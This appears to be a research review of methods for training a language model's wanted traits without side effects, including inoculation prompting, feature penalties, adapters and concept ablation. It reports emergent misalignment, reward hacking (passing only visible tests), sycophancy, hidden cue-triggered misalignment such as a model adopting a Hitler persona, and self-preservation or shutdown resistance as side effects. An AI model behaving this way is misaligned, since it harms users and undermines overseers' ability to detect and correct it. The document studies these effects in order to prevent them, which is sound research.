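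In the earlier example with four kinds of answers, accuracy fell by 0.032 per unit of step size with weights of 0.8 on warmth and 0.2 on accuracy. If only accurate answers can earn the warmth reward, accuracy rises by 0.112 instead, and warmth rises by 0.06 rather than 0.18.

The accuracy drop on MATH-500 looks mainly like a failure of optimization, since the covariance of accuracy stayed positive and Qwen3 improved on all three objectives. But how much two rewards conflict can also depend on the model's ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base averaged 505 tokens per answer when trained for accuracy alone, and it may be unable to solve as many problems in 113 tokens. Stopping early would have been a simple remedy, since accuracy under the plain weighted sum peaked at about 0.51 early in training, well above COVER's final 0.435, although clarity may still have been improving at that point.

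## Can one disposition be trained without moving the others?

When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be more cooperative, the models also complied more often with harmful requests. A developer who wants only the cooperation has three options. The first is to penalize this compliance during training, as a breeder does with a restricted selection index. The second is to rewrite the examples or prompts so that training on them no longer increases compliance along with cooperation. The third is to change the model so that cooperation training affects compliance less, as a breeder might try to break a genetic correlation.

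Most experiments on these options deal with emergent misalignment or with pairs of harmless habits such as writing in Spanish and in capital letters.

### Penalizing the unwanted change

COVER and OrthAlign protect one objective by adjusting the reward weights or restricting the parameter updates. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead put a penalty on features inside the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice, after which 40 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. By steering both this model and the original, they found 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the fine-tuned model. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a different loss:

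total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of the squared excesses, summed over the 20 features

A feature's excess is how far it has moved past its level in the original model, counting only movement in the direction associated with misalignment.

Misalignment fell to 21 percent when λ was 1,000. It fell to 2.8 percent when λ was 100,000, but 12 percent of the answers became incoherent. The same 20 features also worked when the wrong advice was about other subjects. Across six fields, with λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 percent and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models gave the intended wrong advice 4 percent less often than without the penalty.

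Under the rule for a restricted index, the share of the gain kept is 1 minus the squared correlation, so keeping 96 percent would imply a correlation of only 0.2 between wrong advice and general malice. This figure is rough because the rate of wrong advice can't exceed 100 percent, and that ceiling may hide part of the loss. Even a weak correlation can cause a large side effect if training moves a model very easily toward malice.

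When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activity in the penalized layer with that of the original model, so the signal was passing through that layer in features the penalty did not cover. A new search found such features, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Unlike a restricted index, which holds the trait itself constant, the original penalty constrained only 20 features that stood in for it, and longer training brought misalignment back through others.

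### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, leave the example answers unchanged, and remove the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in other conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction but still often wrote in capitals.

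Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish answers less surprising. If the model only has to choose between Spanish and English, the push toward Spanish from one example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. If the instruction raises p from 1 percent to 95 percent, that push falls by a factor of about 20, while the push toward capitals stays about the same. Inoculation therefore changes the pressure from the examples but not the response matrix, so it should help most when the link between two traits comes from the data.

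It also helped against emergent misalignment, although the training examples contain no open malice. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated misaligned answers after training on insecure code and on reward hacking. It also worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes (such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos) that had made the model misaligned. The models still learned the narrow behavior in all three cases. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors had no effect.

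In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how much the method reduces skill. In each of their four experiments, the training data taught a useful skill along with an unwanted behavior.

| Skill | Unwanted behavior | Effect of successful inoculation on the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing only the visible test | More correct solutions |
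| Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best instruction |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | Usually a small loss, but a gain on a related task |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Slightly more persuasive |

The wording of the inoculation instruction matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that drew more of the unwanted behavior from the original model usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the coding experiment with Qwen2-7B, inoculation worked even though no instruction made the original model cheat. Lower surprise can explain this only if the instructions made cheating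 more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction lowered emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a new version of the greatest-common-divisor test that prevents shortcuts. With the instruction placed after the user's message, agreement with wrong answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, which would look like success if agreement were the only measure. But whatever the instruction, the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 percent of their answers. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

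The wanted trait can suffer too. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Is the unwanted trait gone or only hidden?

Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated traits are easy to bring back. A model inoculated during training on insecure code could still give misaligned answers when its prompt included "You write secure code".

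In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other remedies. They asked models ordinary questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent insecure code, 80 percent ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Request to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
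| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Request to answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user asks for it. With the same cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

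In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on many ordinary answers mixed with 90 that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question had the same format as the 90 examples. The team next trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When questioned without it, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers, but the models did so almost every time when the instruction was included. They also called themselves Hitler at substantial rates when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although results varied widely between training runs.

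Inoculation had taught these models when to show the trait, and features of the prompt other than its meaning could trigger it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a possible explanation. In Qwen2.5 models, a suppressed behavior returned more strongly when the prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted this less well, so developers can't rely on a list of suspicious phrases to find every trigger. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors.

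Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training does not avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented token that stood for quarantine. Just mentioning quarantine afterward raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions close to the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce the masking. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation instruction was present after training, 12 percent of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 22 percent if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also stopped similar or opposite instructions from triggering misalignment.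 Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help. RL normally trains a model on its own answers, so these results are relevant to Anthropic's 2025 report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in production RL. Some of the remaining misalignment could still depend on cues the tests did not include.

### Examples and adapters that separate the traits

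Under ordinary inoculation, every training prompt contains the instruction to show the unwanted trait, so no example teaches the model to show the wanted trait without that instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added such examples. In their data, 95 percent of the examples showed both traits and 5 percent showed only the wanted one. They inoculated the mixed examples and gave the clean ones varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait. They also repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

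The clean examples present one trait without the other, as recombination does in a flock. In six experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did and, on average, preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation instruction also helped, but less, so both the repetition and the varied prompts mattered. If a developer mistakes mixed examples for clean ones, the model still picks up the unwanted trait, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so it is better to choose a few clean examples carefully than many carelessly.

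The inoculation prompt could still elicit the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait weakened under the prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but did not disappear.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. Their method has three steps:

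1. They train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. The method works even for behavior that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, the training answers were French text encrypted with a cipher the original model could not use. Models trained with the frozen adapter learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not prevent models from learning it.

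Riché and colleagues also looked for triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had left some. They found none with the basic adapter, and an automated search in two of the experiments found no prompts that made the models more misaligned than the original. They call this search weak evidence, but one reason to expect the result is that users cannot reactivate an adapter that has been removed.

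Averaged over nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Letting training adjust the adapter's strength preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less, and some triggers returned. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage over inoculation prompting is uncertain.

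### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model while it trains. The researchers first find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. For a single direction v of length 1, they replace each activation h with

h − (h · v)v

If the activation h is (3, 4) and the direction v that represents the concept is (1, 0), removing the part of h along v leaves (0, 4). The loss no longer depends on that part, so the gradient can't improve the model's answers by strengthening it. After training, the researchers stop removing it.

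Removing directions during training doesn't require an instruction that the model could learn as a trigger. But if the chosen directions miss part of the concept, training can still use the rest, as it did in the experiment with 20 penalized features. The method also requires the wanted trait to use other directions. If politeness and flattery share most of a direction, removing it to prevent flattery will also hinder training for politeness.

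In the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation had a worse average trade-off between the two traits than inoculation prompting, steering toward the unwanted trait during training, or the adapters. In the three experiments where prompts could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods in those experiments. Results varied so much between experiments that the average does not reliably predict the result for any particular pair of traits.

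### Changing the link between two traits

Inoculation and concept ablation protect a model during one training run. In a 2026 proof of concept, a single researcher tried to change how a model responds to later training. The method uses a "frozen elicitor", an adapter that makes the model show one trait and stays fixed while the model's underlying parameters change.

To link writing in capital letters with a love of owls, the researcher first trained an adapter that made Qwen2.5-3B write in capitals. The researcher then trained only the model's own parameters, using answers that expressed a love of owls when the adapter was attached and ordinary answers when it was detached. Without the adapter, the trained model behaved normally. But when new training made it write in capitals, it also tended to name the owl as its favorite animal. Steering and examples in capitals had the same effect, while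 an instruction to write in capitals did not.

The documents about the duck had created such a link through text. Here the link came from the parameters, and the same method can weaken an existing one. Starting with Qwen2.5-7B, the researcher repeated these steps five times:

1. Train a new adapter on bad medical advice.
2. Freeze it and train the model underneath to answer unrelated prompts as the original model would, alternating between having the adapter attached and detached.
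3. Remove the adapter.

The table shows what happened when new adapters were trained on bad advice before and after the five rounds.

| Bad advice about | Broad misalignment | Bad advice within the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Extreme sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

The five rounds had used only medical advice, yet for finance and sports the correlated response fell by about half or more while the direct response hardly changed. This result comes closer than any other here to breaking a genetic correlation, which selection did in one line of white campion.

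The medical result is less clear because the model also learned to give bad medical advice less well. Broad misalignment still fell proportionally more, from 0.46 to 0.24 times the rate of bad medical advice.

These results are better evidence of a weaker link than a low score after one run would be, because they measure how the model responds to new training. They do not rule out masking. The published tests did not include cues like those of Dubiński and colleagues, and the model may have learned to cancel the effects of adapters similar to those it practiced with. Longer training or training all the parameters might overcome this cancellation. The models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and nobody has reported the effects on other aspects of alignment.

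### Do these methods protect traits nobody thought to measure?

Inoculation prompting requires developers to know what they want to prevent, as Wichers and colleagues point out. However, a broad description can be enough. The instruction about a malicious assistant worked for data on unpopular tastes, where the harm was far from obvious. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without naming it, to prevent a secret trigger from causing misalignment.

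Such an instruction probably has limits. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training for rule-based ethics raised self-preservation, which belonged to none of their three groups of dispositions. An instruction about general malice might therefore not prevent this increase, and few developers would think to add one about self-preservation to a dataset on ethics. Researchers could test this by scoring all 24 dispositions after training with and without inoculation.

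Penalizing chosen features and removing chosen concepts share a weakness: anything not on the list can still change. The nearest counterpart to breeders' selection for general fitness is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to those of the original model. It needs no list of traits, but it also hinders wanted changes. Riché and colleagues found that the KL penalty performed worst overall of the established methods they compared, even when they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment.

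The frozen-elicitor method also uses the original model as its standard, so in principle it can counteract side effects that nobody has named. It avoids some of the drawbacks of an ordinary KL penalty because it comes before the task training and leaves that training unrestricted. But it can only correct differences that appear in the model's answers to the practice prompts. If training on bad medical advice made a model resist shutdown and no practice prompt elicited that resistance, the five rounds would provide no direct signal against it.
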